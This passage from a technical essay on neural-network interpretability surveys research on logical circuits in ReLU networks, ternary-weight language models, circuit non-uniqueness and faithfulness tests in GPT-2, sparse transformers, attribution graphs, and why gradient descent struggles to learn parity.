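This simplifies to (s ≥ 0.5) AND (s ≤ 1.5). When the inputs are bits, the first comparison is OR and the second is NOT AND, which gives the familiar four-gate circuit. Unlike that circuit, the new description also covers inputs between 0 and 1. For example, it correctly gives the network's output on (0.5, 0.5) as 1.

Snyder and Vishwanath prove that every fully connected ReLU classifier has such a decomposition, so having one is no evidence that a network computes digitally, although a small one is informative. They trained a network with about 700,000 parameters to separate two classes of points in the plane, and reduced its decisions exactly to an OR of six linear classifiers, each of which works like a single threshold neuron.

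They also trained networks to distinguish handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. The intermediate classifiers in the resulting logical circuits almost always picked out individual digits, although the training labels only distinguished the two groups. In one badly overfitted network, a component had memorised the 4s in the training data. Replacing that component in the logical circuit with a newly trained one raised accuracy on new images from 78% to 83%. This suggests that the components were more than an arbitrary way of rewriting the network.

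The method still leaves a lot of analogue computation. Its logic operates on the outputs of linear classifiers, which take continuous inputs, and it reproduces the network's yes-or-no answer but not the numerical output that determines it. The circuit also doesn't follow the network's own layers. To keep the circuit small, Snyder and Vishwanath need to know which combinations of neurons are active along the boundary between the classes. They had no efficient way to find these combinations from the weights, which makes the method hard to use on inputs with many dimensions.

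### What low precision shows

Wyeth's main evidence for digital networks was that engineers can reduce the precision of weights with little loss of performance. Researchers have since reduced precision much further in language models. In *BitNet b1.58 2B4T Technical Report*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model with two billion weights, nearly all of which are −1, 0 or 1 when the model runs, or about 1.58 (log₂ 3) bits each. The model averaged 54.2 on a set of standard benchmarks, while five ordinary models of similar size averaged between 42.1 and 55.2.

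Larger models can work with such weights too. In July 2026, PrismML released Bonsai 27B, derived from the 27-billion-parameter model Qwen3.6 27B. According to PrismML's *Ternary Bonsai 27B gguf* (2026), the version with three-valued weights kept 94.6% of the original's average score on 15 benchmarks, and the two-valued version kept 89.5%. In *Breaking the 1.58-bit Barrier for Ternary LLMs*, Georganas, Heinecke and Dubey (2026) measured 29 models with three-valued weights and found that up to 51.5% of the weights were zero, so they act as missing connections.

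These results show that language models do not need finely graded weights. They are weaker evidence about models trained in the ordinary way and rounded afterwards, which is the case Wyeth had in mind. Ma and colleagues compared their two-billion-weight model with two much larger ones that others had reduced to three-valued weights after training. Their model scored 60.7 on a set of benchmarks, while the larger models averaged about 50. PrismML reports that a conventional compression of Qwen3.6 to 2.8 bits per weight kept 85.5% of its average score, but that its score on a difficult mathematics contest fell from 93.3 to 57.5.

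A network with coarse weights can still use finer values elsewhere. In the model of Ma and colleagues, the activations that enter each layer are 8-bit integers, which have about 256 levels. *Hardware Generation and Exploration of Lookup Table-Based Accelerators for 1.58-bit LLM Inference* (2026) compares several similar models, whose activations have 4, 8 or 16 bits. The sums need even more precision. A neuron that adds a thousand 8-bit values, each with a plus or minus sign, can get any whole number from about −127,000 to 127,000, which takes 18 bits to store exactly. Bonsai multiplies each group of 128 weights by a shared 16-bit scale factor and keeps its normalization steps in higher precision. *TernaryLM* (2026) reports that the layers near a model's input and output benefit most from extra bits.

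A three-valued weight determines whether a neuron adds, subtracts or ignores an input, but the input can still be graded, whereas a logic gate's input is either 0 or 1.

An analogue computation can tolerate rounding because independent errors partly cancel when many values are added. Suppose a neuron adds a thousand inputs that are all evidence for the same conclusion, and rounding the weights introduces an independent error into each. The total evidence grows in proportion to the number of inputs, but the typical total error grows only with the square root of that number, so it is about 32 times the typical error in one input. The network could therefore be robust because it averages many imprecise values, even if none of them are bits.

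*Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (Li, 2024) tests more directly whether coarse weights lead to digital algorithms. Li repeated the modular-addition experiment with two-valued and three-valued weights, hoping the network would learn a discrete method that was easier to understand. Like the ordinary network, it used a few key frequencies, but extra noise made it harder to interpret.

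This is evidence, though not decisive, against inferring that a network computes digitally because its weights are coarse. Li could not get the network to train with two-valued weights in the layers that convert symbols into activations and activations into answers, so he left those layers at full precision. Those layers could store cosines and sines as accurately as before. He also did not establish exactly which wave-based algorithm the network learned.

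His network also relied on continuous values during training. Rounding has no useful slope, so engineers usually keep a precise copy of each weight, round it when they run the network, and update the precise copy as if the rounding had not happened. Ma and colleagues published both the three-valued weights and the 16-bit copies they used in training. Li suspects that because training still depends on gradients, a network with coarse weights is unlikely to learn a fundamentally different discrete algorithm.

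### Networks trained as logic gates

If gradients are the obstacle, one remedy is to train without them. In *Learning with Boolean threshold functions*, Elser and Lal (2026) require every value in a network to be −1 or 1. Each unit outputs the sign of a weighted sum, which must be at least a certain distance, called the margin, from zero.

A large margin forces the units to behave like simple gates. Suppose a unit has m inputs and the squares of its weights must add up to m. If it relies equally on three inputs and ignores the rest, each of those three weights has size √(m/3). Three values of −1 or 1 cannot add up to zero, so the weighted sum is always at least √(m/3) from zero. A unit that relies on more inputs has to divide the same total among more weights, and it cannot reach that margin on every combination of inputs. Requiring a margin of √(m/3) therefore leaves only units that copy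 one input or take the majority of three, as long as each unit receives all the relevant combinations of inputs during training. The majority of three is an AND of two inputs when the third is fixed at −1, and an OR when the third is fixed at 1.

Elser and Lal find the weights by satisfying constraints instead of reducing a loss. They give every unit its own copy of its inputs and weights for every training example. Constraint A requires each unit to be consistent with its own copies. Constraint B requires connected units to agree on the values that pass between them and every example to use the same weights. If z is a list of all these numbers, P_A(z) is the nearest list that satisfies A, and P_B(z) is the nearest that satisfies B. Each step of the method applies the rule

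z′ = z + β(P_B(2P_A(z) − z) − P_A(z))

where β sets the size of the step. When the two terms in the bracket are equal, they give a list that satisfies both constraints, and the search is over. Their difference can grow along the way, which helps the method leave places where the constraints nearly meet but never do.

Given the multiplication table for two-bit numbers, the method found a circuit with eight AND gates, one OR gate and some NOTs. An exhaustive search showed that the smallest possible circuit has eight two-input gates, one fewer than the method used. Elser and Lal also generated data from random five-layer circuits that map 32-bit strings to 32-bit strings. With 256 or more examples, their method's accuracy on new strings approached 100%. A standard ReLU network trained by gradient descent on the same data showed no sign of approaching 100%.

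The comparison favours their method, because they gave it the right number of layers and restricted it to the kinds of gates that had produced the data. Gradient descent also did better with an added penalty that favoured sparse connections, with only a few sizeable weights into each neuron. This penalty let the standard network reach 100% accuracy on new examples from a simple cellular automaton, in which each cell's next value depends on its own current value and those of its two neighbours. But the network struggled even to fit the training data when each example covered two steps of the automaton instead of one.

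The method worked less well on data that did not come from logic problems. When Elser and Lal used it to summarise a thousand images of handwritten 4s with 16 typical examples, no exact solution existed. The best approximate solution reproduced 81.0% of the pixels, slightly fewer than a simple clustering method. They expect language to suit Boolean networks better, since a prefix or suffix is either present or absent, but they have not yet tested this.

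Differentiable logic-gate networks keep gradient descent and change the gates instead. Each gate is replaced with a formula that gives the same output when the inputs are 0 or 1 and varies smoothly in between, so that it has a slope. For inputs a and b, ab works for AND, and a + b − ab works for OR. A unit begins as a weighted mixture of possible gates, gradient descent adjusts the weights, and after training the engineer keeps only the gate with the largest weight. Elser and Lal mention these networks as an earlier approach but did not include them in their comparisons.

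Replacing each trained mixture of gates with a single gate can change the network's answers. Suppose a unit ends training as 60% AND and 40% OR. On the input (1, 0), AND gives 0 and OR gives 1, so the mixture gives 0.4. Three such units add up to 1.2, enough to pass a threshold of 1, but once each becomes a pure AND gate, they add up to 0 and the answer changes. The conversion changes little if training has already pushed every mixture close to a single gate. Otherwise, the network's answers may depend on the intermediate values that the conversion removes, so researchers have to measure its accuracy again afterward.

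## Whether a network has one circuit, and how well it fits

Nanda and colleagues could account for nearly everything in their modular-addition network because it performed only one task. A language model uses the same weights for many tasks, so researchers usually choose one behaviour and look for the part of the model, or circuit, that produces it. Whatever role training has in explaining the model, we can ask how closely the circuit matches the finished model and whether a different circuit would match it just as well.

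### Finding and checking a circuit

A common test case is indirect object identification. Given the words "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to", a language model should continue with "Mary". Researchers have often studied this task in GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. They represent the model as a graph of attention heads and blocks of neurons, with about 32,500 edges between them. They then write many similar prompts with different names and measure how much higher the model scores the right name than the wrong one.

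Researchers find the circuit by removing edges and keeping the ones that matter. Some methods test edges one at a time and delete each one whose removal barely changes the output. Others use gradients to estimate the effects of all the individual removals at once. Still others give each edge an adjustable switch and use gradient descent to turn off as many as possible while the model still performs the task.

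When researchers remove an edge, the node it fed still needs an input. They can use zero or the average value over many texts. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) describes a third option, which is to take the value from a slightly different prompt. Suppose the model has to complete "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a number above 73. Researchers run the model on the same sentence with 1901 in place of 1973, which keeps the grammar but allows almost any two-digit ending. They then use the activations from that run for the removed edges.

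The choice matters even in the XOR network with output h₁ − 2h₂. On the input (0, 1), h₂ is already 0, so setting it to zero changes nothing. But replacing it with its average over the four inputs, 0.25, lowers the output from 1 to 0.5. So h₂ seems irrelevant on this input under the first method and important under the second.

Researchers usually test whether a circuit is sufficient for a behaviour by running it with the rest of the model removed. They may also remove the circuit from the full model to see whether the model can still produce the behaviour.

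### Counting explanations in tiny networks

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether checks like these single out one explanation. They used networks small enough to try every possibility. Their main example computes XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each. Each explanation they looked for states which logic gates the network uses and which neurons act as those gates.

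One strategy is to find a circuit first and interpret it afterwards. Méloux and colleagues tried every combination of neurons and connections and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. For each neuron in each circuit, they listed the gates that were consistent with its activations. The circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

A single neuron can have several interpretations, depending on which activations we count as 0 and which as 1. The unit h₁ in the simpler XOR network takes the values 0, 1 and 2. It is an OR gate if we draw the line between 0 and 1, and an AND gate if we draw it between 1 and 2. The AND interpretation fails in that network because h₂ is also an AND gate, and two copies of AND can't determine XOR. A network with more neurons has more ways to supply the missing information, so more interpretations can work.

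The other strategy starts with a hypothetical arrangement of gates and searches for neurons that behave like them. To test a match, researchers run the network on one input, replace the values of the chosen neurons with their values from another input, and check whether the output changes as it would if the corresponding gate's value had changed. Méloux and colleagues listed 56 ways to build XOR from AND, OR and NOT within their limit on depth. They tried only two of these on the example network and found 159 ways to place them that passed every test, including at least one for each arrangement.

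The ambiguity grew with network size. As the researchers increased each hidden layer from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement of an algorithm. The circuit figures are underestimates because the search skipped the largest circuits and any gate spread over several neurons.

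Such small networks may be unusually ambiguous because their tasks are so simple. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several gates at once, the number of explanations fell significantly, though only up to four gates. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. Its last few layers had only three neurons each but still contained 3,209 circuits that reproduced their output.

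### Many circuits in GPT-2

A network that performs many tasks, such as GPT-2, can also have more than one circuit for the same task. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found one circuit for identifying indirect objects, then searched for another while penalizing reuse of the first circuit's edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared only 96. On every prompt, each circuit gave the right name a higher score than the wrong one when run alone, with all other edges set to zero.

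When the researchers removed either circuit and kept the rest of the model, it chose the right name only about 46% of the time, slightly worse than a coin toss. This is strange if the circuits are independent mechanisms, because removing the first leaves more than 90% of the second in place, along with most of the model. The 96 edges that the circuits share may be essential, or each circuit may work properly only when nearly everything else is switched off.

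Chen and colleagues repeated the search 20 times. Only 11 edges appeared in all 20 circuits, while 7,382 appeared in at least one. The penalty was not the main reason for this variation, because 20 searches without it, from different random starts, had only 20 edges in common. Three of the 11 shared edges formed a path that achieved 86.7% accuracy on its own. When the researchers separated the prompts by which of the two names appeared first, they found accurate circuits without any of these three edges for each group, although the path had looked indispensable before the split.

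This suggests that "the circuit for indirect objects" depends partly on which prompts researchers group together. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports similar variation in GPT-2. A circuit found on prompts with filler text scored 0.33 for faithfulness on ordinary prompts about two people, but −0.18 on prompts about three.

Chen and colleagues argue that so many circuits exist because many different selections of edges add up to nearly the same final preference for one name. Suppose there are 20 edges, each adding between 0 and 1 to that preference. There are 184,756 ways to choose ten of them, and every total is between 0 and 10. If we divide that range into 1,000 equal intervals, at least one interval must contain the totals of 185 or more selections. A real model has far more edges, and small differences in the total don't matter as long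 as the model still prefers the right name. The proof assumes that the effects of edges approximately add up, which is less plausible when researchers remove most of the model.

By the same argument, matching one preference is weak evidence that a circuit is the model's mechanism. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues ran a different search method repeatedly and compared the circuits it found. When the circuits only had to choose the right name, the least similar pair shared 6.4% of their combined edges. When they had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word, the figure was 34%. Chen and colleagues attribute the increase to extra edges that preserve the rest of the output and have little to do with the task. The increase may also mean that some of the ambiguity comes from requiring circuits to match too little of the model's output.

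### Whether there has to be one explanation

Some of these explanations can be true together. Suppose a network adds the outputs of the counting and comparing networks for XOR, so it outputs 2 when XOR is 1 and 0 otherwise. If we delete either half, the other still computes XOR, so a complete explanation would mention both circuits. But two explanations conflict if one calls a neuron an OR gate and the other calls the same neuron an AND gate. Méloux and colleagues count both cases as incompatible explanations, so their totals overstate the number of conflicts.

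They also discuss the pragmatic response of accepting any explanation that lets researchers predict and control the network. They point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. This comparison is reassuring only if rival circuits also agree on everything we might want to predict. Circuits that agree on a set of test prompts may still disagree on a new prompt, or about what will happen when an engineer edits a particular neuron.

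Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate in their experiments, and they doubt that an explanation should be rejected for having one more node than an entirely different one. They suggest stricter criteria that require an explanation to account for all the network's internal states and justify leaving anything out.

### Tests of published circuits

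Even if several circuits are acceptable, each should at least have the properties that researchers claim for it. In 2024, Shi and colleagues turned these claims into statistical tests and applied them to six circuits from earlier work. Two came from transformers compiled from short programs, so their true structure was known in advance. The other four came from trained models and included the GPT-2 circuits for names and for years. The remaining two came from smaller transformers. The induction circuit continues a repeated pattern, such as completing "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley", and the other circuit fills in variable names in the documentation of Python functions.

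The equivalence test compares the circuit's score with the full model's on each prompt. If the circuit is as good as the model, each should beat the other about equally often. For the independence test, researchers remove the circuit and check whether the remaining network's scores are still statistically related to the full model's. If they are, the circuit is missing something relevant. The minimality test checks for unnecessary edges. Shi and colleagues added random paths to the circuit and measured how much difference removing an edge from one of those paths made. If removing one of the circuit's own edges makes no more difference than that, the edge is probably unnecessary.

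| Circuit from a trained model | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Python documentation | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Names (GPT-2) | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Years (GPT-2) | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The circuits from the compiled programs behaved as they should, which suggests the tests were reasonable. A pass is still weaker evidence than a failure, because a circuit passes the equivalence or independence test whenever the test finds no fault. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often these tests miss a real fault.

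The failed circuits for names and years were still significantly more faithful than random circuits 90% as large as the whole model. But the researchers could remove about a fifth of the edges in the circuit for names, and half of those in the circuit for years, without making them less faithful. Another result casts doubt on the common check of removing a circuit and measuring the damage. When Shi and colleagues replaced activations with ones from altered prompts, removing either circuit did more damage than removing the entire model. The effect disappeared when they used zeros instead, so it probably reflects the method of removal more than the circuits.

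### Training networks to have small circuits

If circuits in ordinary networks are hard to isolate, engineers could train networks whose circuits are easier to find. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, did this at OpenAI with language models trained on Python code. After each update, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. Each neuron then has few input and output connections, which makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

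They wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit with a loss of at most 0.15, which roughly means giving the right answer a probability of at least 86%. They fixed each part outside the circuit at its average value. On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, "dense" models that were equally good at predicting Python code.

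In one task, the model must close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects a quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Near the end of the model, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where that value determines the closing mark. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the circuit's connections as sufficient and necessary for the task.

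Gao and colleagues used a circuit for closing lists to predict a mistake that the complete model makes. The model has to output one closing bracket after a simple list and two after a list inside another list. The circuit detects opening brackets, averages this signal over all the preceding text, and compares the average with a threshold. As a simplified example, suppose the threshold is 0.15. Ten symbols with two opening brackets give an average of 0.2, so the model correctly closes both lists. If the inner list is longer and there are 20 symbols, the average falls to 0.1 and the model closes only one. The researchers confirmed that long lists cause this mistake in the complete model, and also in dense models of similar ability.

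This is good evidence that the circuit describes something the model really does, because nobody had used long lists to find it. The circuit also uses another analogue method, since the model stores bracket depth in the strength of a signal. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that some features carry information in their size, not only in whether they are on or off.

Making a model sparser without making it larger makes it worse at predicting text, and sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the best dense ones. They have also trained sparse models alongside dense ones, with "bridges" that translate between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more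 likely to output the other mark. They call these results preliminary.

### Readable circuits that misdescribe the model

A replication in 2026 confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits, but found that these circuits can misrepresent the models they come from. It took models trained on simple stories and tested them on three tasks. The tasks were to choose "he" or "she" after a name, to choose "him" or "her" to refer to the first of two people, and to end a sentence with a question mark or a full stop. The circuits looked easy to interpret. Sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model on both pronoun tasks, but only two of the sparse models did on the punctuation task.

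The same pruning method also found a circuit for a nonsense task, which was to continue with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. Nothing suggests that the model had learned this rule, yet about 30 nodes were enough to follow it with more than 95% accuracy. About 10 nodes were enough for the ordinary task with "he" and "she".

Pruning can create new behaviour because removing a component changes the output. Suppose two components always add 3 and −3 to the score for "when". Together they have no effect, but removing the second raises the score by 3. Someone choosing among thousands of possible removals can combine such changes to produce almost any simple behaviour.

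Individual parts also changed roles after pruning. In the full model, one attention head attended from the end of the sentence to the name. In the pruned circuit it attended equally to every word, and still worked because the remaining nodes responded only to names. Another node was positive for men's names in the full model but negative for women's names after pruning, so a label based on the circuit would have been wrong about the full model.

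The pruned circuits failed most clearly on prompts that the pruning method had not seen. The researcher pruned the model for the task of choosing "him" or "her", using only stories about one man and one woman. On these stories, a circuit can answer correctly by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. The two rules give different answers when both people have the same gender, and the full model was right on those prompts 81% of the time. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 produced a circuit with a low enough loss, but many of these circuits gave the right answer almost no probability on the same-gender prompts, so they had followed the second rule.

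The replication set removed nodes to zero, while Gao and colleagues set them to their average values. Using averages might have given more faithful circuits, but circuits found that way needed about 100 nodes even to choose between "he" and "she". The findings count against this way of extracting circuits more than against sparse training. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) supports sparse training with different evidence. It reports that many single nonzero weights in sparse models have a meaning that researchers can identify, which is not true of dense models. Gao and colleagues had warned that using averages is an imperfect test. They thought full confidence would require something like causal scrubbing, in which researchers replace activations with others that should be equivalent if their explanation is right.

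### Attribution graphs for large models

Companies are unlikely to replace their best models with sparse ones, so researchers also need methods for existing models. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic developed one in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). They train a substitute for the model's neurons, made of features that are active only occasionally and often easier to interpret than neurons. Their largest substitute for the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features. For a given prompt, they calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the next word, and they call the result an attribution graph.

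In one example, the model reads "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" and completes the abbreviation with "DAG". The graph shows features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each strengthens features for writing that word's first letter, and together these make the model more likely to write "DAG".

The substitute does not reproduce the original very closely. In a test on a smaller, 18-layer model, the largest substitute chose the same next word as the original on 50% of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues excluded prompts on which the original was wrong or more than 80% confident, so the figure describes fairly difficult cases. A substitute can also reach the same word by different steps, so the figure does not measure the share of prompts that attribution graphs explain.

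For each graph, the researchers therefore correct the substitute by adding back whatever it got wrong on that prompt, and they keep the original model's attention patterns fixed. The corrected version always gives exactly the original output, so this agreement is no evidence that the graph shows the right mechanism. A better test is to change a feature in the original model and check whether other features and the output respond as the graph predicts. Ameisen and colleagues found that they generally did, with some exceptions.

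Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph shows what information the model moved between words but not why. In the abbreviation example, "National" seems to have little effect, perhaps because it acts mainly by directing attention. The graphs are also large. Pruning typically removes about nine tenths of the nodes, with a 20% reduction in the behaviour explained, but often leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

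In May 2025 Anthropic released software for making these graphs for models whose weights are public. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes the graphs as only partially revealing a model's steps. *ADAG* (2026) tries to make them less work to read by grouping related features and describing the groups automatically. Its test case is a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Researchers had already traced this question in Claude Haiku and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and found that both models first recall Texas and then its capital. The agreement is encouraging, but people had interpreted both sets of graphs by hand and could have favoured the same plausible explanation.

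### The difficulty of finding the smallest circuit

Researchers often look for the smallest faithful circuit, but none of these methods is sure to find it. Even a network with 100 neurons has about 10³⁰ subsets of neurons. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) shows that, unless P equals NP, no efficient method can find the smallest circuit in every standard layered network, even if the circuit only has to match the network on one input. The problem is still hard when the network has only a few layers, and for many versions of it no efficient method can guarantee an answer close to the best one.

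Finding a circuit that matches the network on every input is harder still, because each candidate circuit requires another search for an input on which it fails. Some problems of this kind belong to a class that complexity theorists believe is harder than NP. Adolfi and colleagues think the difference between matching on known inputs and matching on all inputs helps explain why circuits that look faithful in tests often fail elsewhere.

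Adolfi and colleagues also found a more modest problem that is easy to solve, which is to find a circuit that works but stops working when one particular neuron is removed. They call such a circuit quasi-minimal. To find one, they list the neurons in any order and consider circuits made of the first k. The circuit matches the network when k includes every neuron and fails when k is zero, so somewhere in the list, adding one neuron must change it from failing to matching. They test the halfway point, keep the half of the list that contains such a change, and repeat. This takes about 20 tests for a million neurons. The search identifies one neuron that matters to the circuit, but the circuit may contain many others that do not.

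These results about difficulty concern only the worst case, as does the NP-completeness result that supports Wyeth's doubts. Adolfi and colleagues take the failures of existing methods as a sign that real networks are difficult too. But those methods may also fail because researchers give them poor criteria, as the experiments with GPT-2 suggest. A useful explanation also may not require the smallest circuit.

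### Proofs about circuits

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish four meanings of "minimal" with a small example. A network has six components, and its output is the XOR of all of them:

| Component | Value |
|---|---|
| v₁ | x₂ |
| v₂ and v₃ | x₁ |
| v₄ and v₅ | x₁ XOR x₂ |
| v₆ | 0 |

Equal values cancel under XOR, so the output is x₂. The first five components also give x₂, and removing v₁ from them changes the output, so they are a quasi-minimal circuit. The circuit {v₁, v₂, v₃} meets a stricter condition, because removing any one component breaks it. However, removing both v₂ and v₃ leaves v₁, which still works. The circuit {v₂, v₄} meets an even stricter condition, because no smaller selection of its components works. The smallest circuit is v₁ alone.

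Hadad and colleagues then used software that can prove statements about a network over a continuous range of inputs, in this case every small change to a given image. They used it to prove that the outputs of the network and the circuit never differ by more than a chosen amount when both get the same input. They removed components one at a time, keeping each removal only if the proof still succeeded.

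Hadad and colleagues compared the new method with the usual one, which checks sampled images, on four standard image-recognition networks. Between 9.5% and 46.5% of the circuits from the usual method stayed faithful across the whole range of small changes. All the circuits from the new method did, and they were only slightly larger. But for the slowest network, the new method took about 50 minutes on average to find a circuit, compared with about a quarter of a second for the usual method. The networks were tiny compared with language models, and Hadad and colleagues say that proof software cannot yet handle the best models.

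They also proved that some circuits stay faithful when the removed components take any values within the range they can reach on a given set of inputs. This addresses the main problem in the replication with sparse models, where a circuit might work only because the researcher set the other nodes to exactly zero. Only 33% to 63% of the circuits that Hadad and colleagues found by setting removed components to zero or to average values passed this test.

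Under certain conditions, combining the two requirements also ensures that adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. So if removing a group of components leaves the circuit faithful, removing just one of them does too. The method therefore cannot stop at a circuit like {v₁, v₂, v₃}. It always reaches a circuit from which no group can be removed without making it unfaithful.

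Even a proof that a circuit is faithful would not show that it is the only explanation. In the small example, {v₁} and {v₂, v₄} both give the right output on every possible input, but {v₁} reads the answer directly while {v₂, v₄} calculates it from two intermediate values. Such proofs make predictions more reliable, but researchers still have to decide which faithful circuit describes the network best.

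### Bounds on what a circuit leaves out

Every circuit account leaves something out as unimportant. In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should prove a limit on how much the omitted parts could affect the output. Suppose a circuit omits 1,000 components, and each can change the score for an answer by at most 0.001. If their effects are independent and equally likely to raise or lower the score, the total change is typically no more than about 0.03. If an unusual input makes them all push in the same direction, the total could reach 1, which might be enough to change the answer. Tests on ordinary prompts could easily miss such an input.

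This gap matters for safety because the behaviour that worries an auditor may be rare. Greenspan and colleagues want guarantees that, given the simplified description, changing only the omitted parts cannot alter a chosen behaviour by more than a stated amount. They call this separation of scales. They argue that current tools are designed for accurate reconstruction or easy interpretation and cannot provide such a guarantee.

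They look to renormalisation for a method. Renormalisation is a set of techniques physicists use to replace a detailed description of a system with a coarser one. A physicist might combine neighbouring atoms in a magnet into blocks, work out how the blocks affect each other, and repeat the process. Some details matter less with each step, and in favourable cases the physicist can prove how little they affect the large-scale result. The equivalent for a neural network would start with many fine features, combine or discard some, and track the largest error this could cause.

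Greenspan and colleagues present this as a research agenda, and it has obvious obstacles. Atoms in a magnet mostly affect their neighbours, which helps physicists limit the influence of distant details, but it is not clear what counts as a neighbour inside a neural network. Not every physical system allows such a separation, either. Greenspan and colleagues expect to establish it first in toy models and under restricted conditions.

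## Small circuits that gradient descent cannot learn

Even when a small circuit faithfully describes a trained network, its size alone does not explain why gradient descent found it. The standard example is parity, which has very small circuits. A simple algorithm can identify the right one from a few hundred examples, yet neural networks trained in the usual way often do no better than guessing.

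### The hidden-subset game

Someone secretly chooses a subset S of n positions, with all 2ⁿ subsets equally likely. The learner sees random strings of n bits, with each bit equally likely to be 0 or 1. Each string is labeled with the parity of its bits at the positions in S, and the learner has to predict the labels of new strings. If n is 4 and S contains positions 1 and 3, the string 1100 has the label 1 and the string 1011 has the label 0.

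If S has k positions, k − 1 XOR gates can compute the label. No circuit of two-input gates can use fewer, because all k bits affect the answer and each gate merges only two signals into one. The gates can be arranged in a balanced binary tree with a depth of about log₂ k. For 50 relevant bits out of 100, the circuit has 49 XOR gates and a depth of six.

A small ReLU network can compute the label too. Let s be the number of ones among the relevant bits. The network for XOR from the beginning extends to

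y = ReLU(s) − 2ReLU(s − 1) + 2ReLU(s − 2) − …

with k hidden units. As s increases from 0 to k, the output alternates between 0 and 1. Parity is therefore expressible, and the learner's only difficulty is to find out which positions belong to S.

### Finding the subset with linear algebra

Let sᵢ be 1 if position i belongs to S and 0 if it does not. The label is then s₁x₁ + s₂x₂ + … + sₙxₙ in arithmetic modulo 2, so each example gives a linear equation in the unknowns. Here are four examples with n = 4:

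| String | Label | Equation modulo 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1100 | 1 | s₁ + s₂ = 1 |
| 0110 | 1 | s₂ + s₃ = 1 |
| 1011 | 0 | s₁ + s₃ + s₄ = 0 |
| 0101 | 0 | s₂ + s₄ = 0 |

If we add the first two equations, s₂ appears twice and cancels, which leaves s₁ + s₃ = 0. The third equation then gives s₄ = 0, and the fourth gives s₂ = 0. With s₂ = 0, the first two equations give s₁ = 1 and s₃ = 1, so S contains positions 1 and 3.

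Random examples sometimes repeat information, so the learner needs a few spare ones. A wrong subset gives the wrong label on exactly half of all strings, so it agrees with m random examples with probability 2⁻ᵐ. There are fewer than 2ⁿ wrong subsets, and the chance that any of them survives is therefore below 2ⁿ⁻ᵐ. With 2n examples, this is less than 2⁻ⁿ. In fact, a number of examples only slightly larger than n is enough, as Abbe and Sandon (2018), in *Provable limitations of deep learning*, point out. Solving the equations takes on the order of n³ operations, or about a million for n = 100. (An ideal Bayesian learner would also need few examples, but it would have to weigh every subset.)

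### Why the gradient hides the subset

Gradient descent improves a network gradually, so it needs partial improvements to reduce the error. With parity, a nearly correct guess has almost no advantage over a bad one. Suppose a learner's guess differs from S in a single position. The guess gives the right label exactly when the bit in that position is 0, which is half the time, so even a guess with 99 of 100 positions right is no more accurate than a coin toss.

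In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) turned this observation into a bound on the gradient. If we write each 0 as +1 and each 1 as −1, the parity of the bits in S is their product, χ_S(x). Multiplying the parities of two different subsets leaves the product of the bits that belong to only one of them. That product is +1 and −1 equally often, so its average is zero, which means that any two distinct parities are uncorrelated.

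Now take any network with output p(x), and let the loss be half the mean squared error. For a particular weight w, let g(x) be the rate at which the output changes with w. The slope of the loss with respect to w is

average of p(x)g(x) − average of χ_S(x)g(x)

Only the second term depends on the hidden subset. Call it c_S. Because the 2ⁿ parities are uncorrelated and each has an average square of 1, they behave like perpendicular axes in the space of functions, and the numbers c_S are the coordinates of g along those axes. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squares of the coordinates add up to the squared length of g:

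Σ c_S² = average of g(x)²

The sum has 2ⁿ terms, so the average value of c_S² is 1/2ⁿ times the average of g². Summing over all the weights gives the bound of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues. The part of the loss gradient that varies with S has an average squared length of at most G²/2ⁿ, where G² is the average squared length of the gradient of the network's output. A network can be sensitive to a few subsets, but no architecture or setting of the weights makes it sensitive to most of them unless G is exponentially large.

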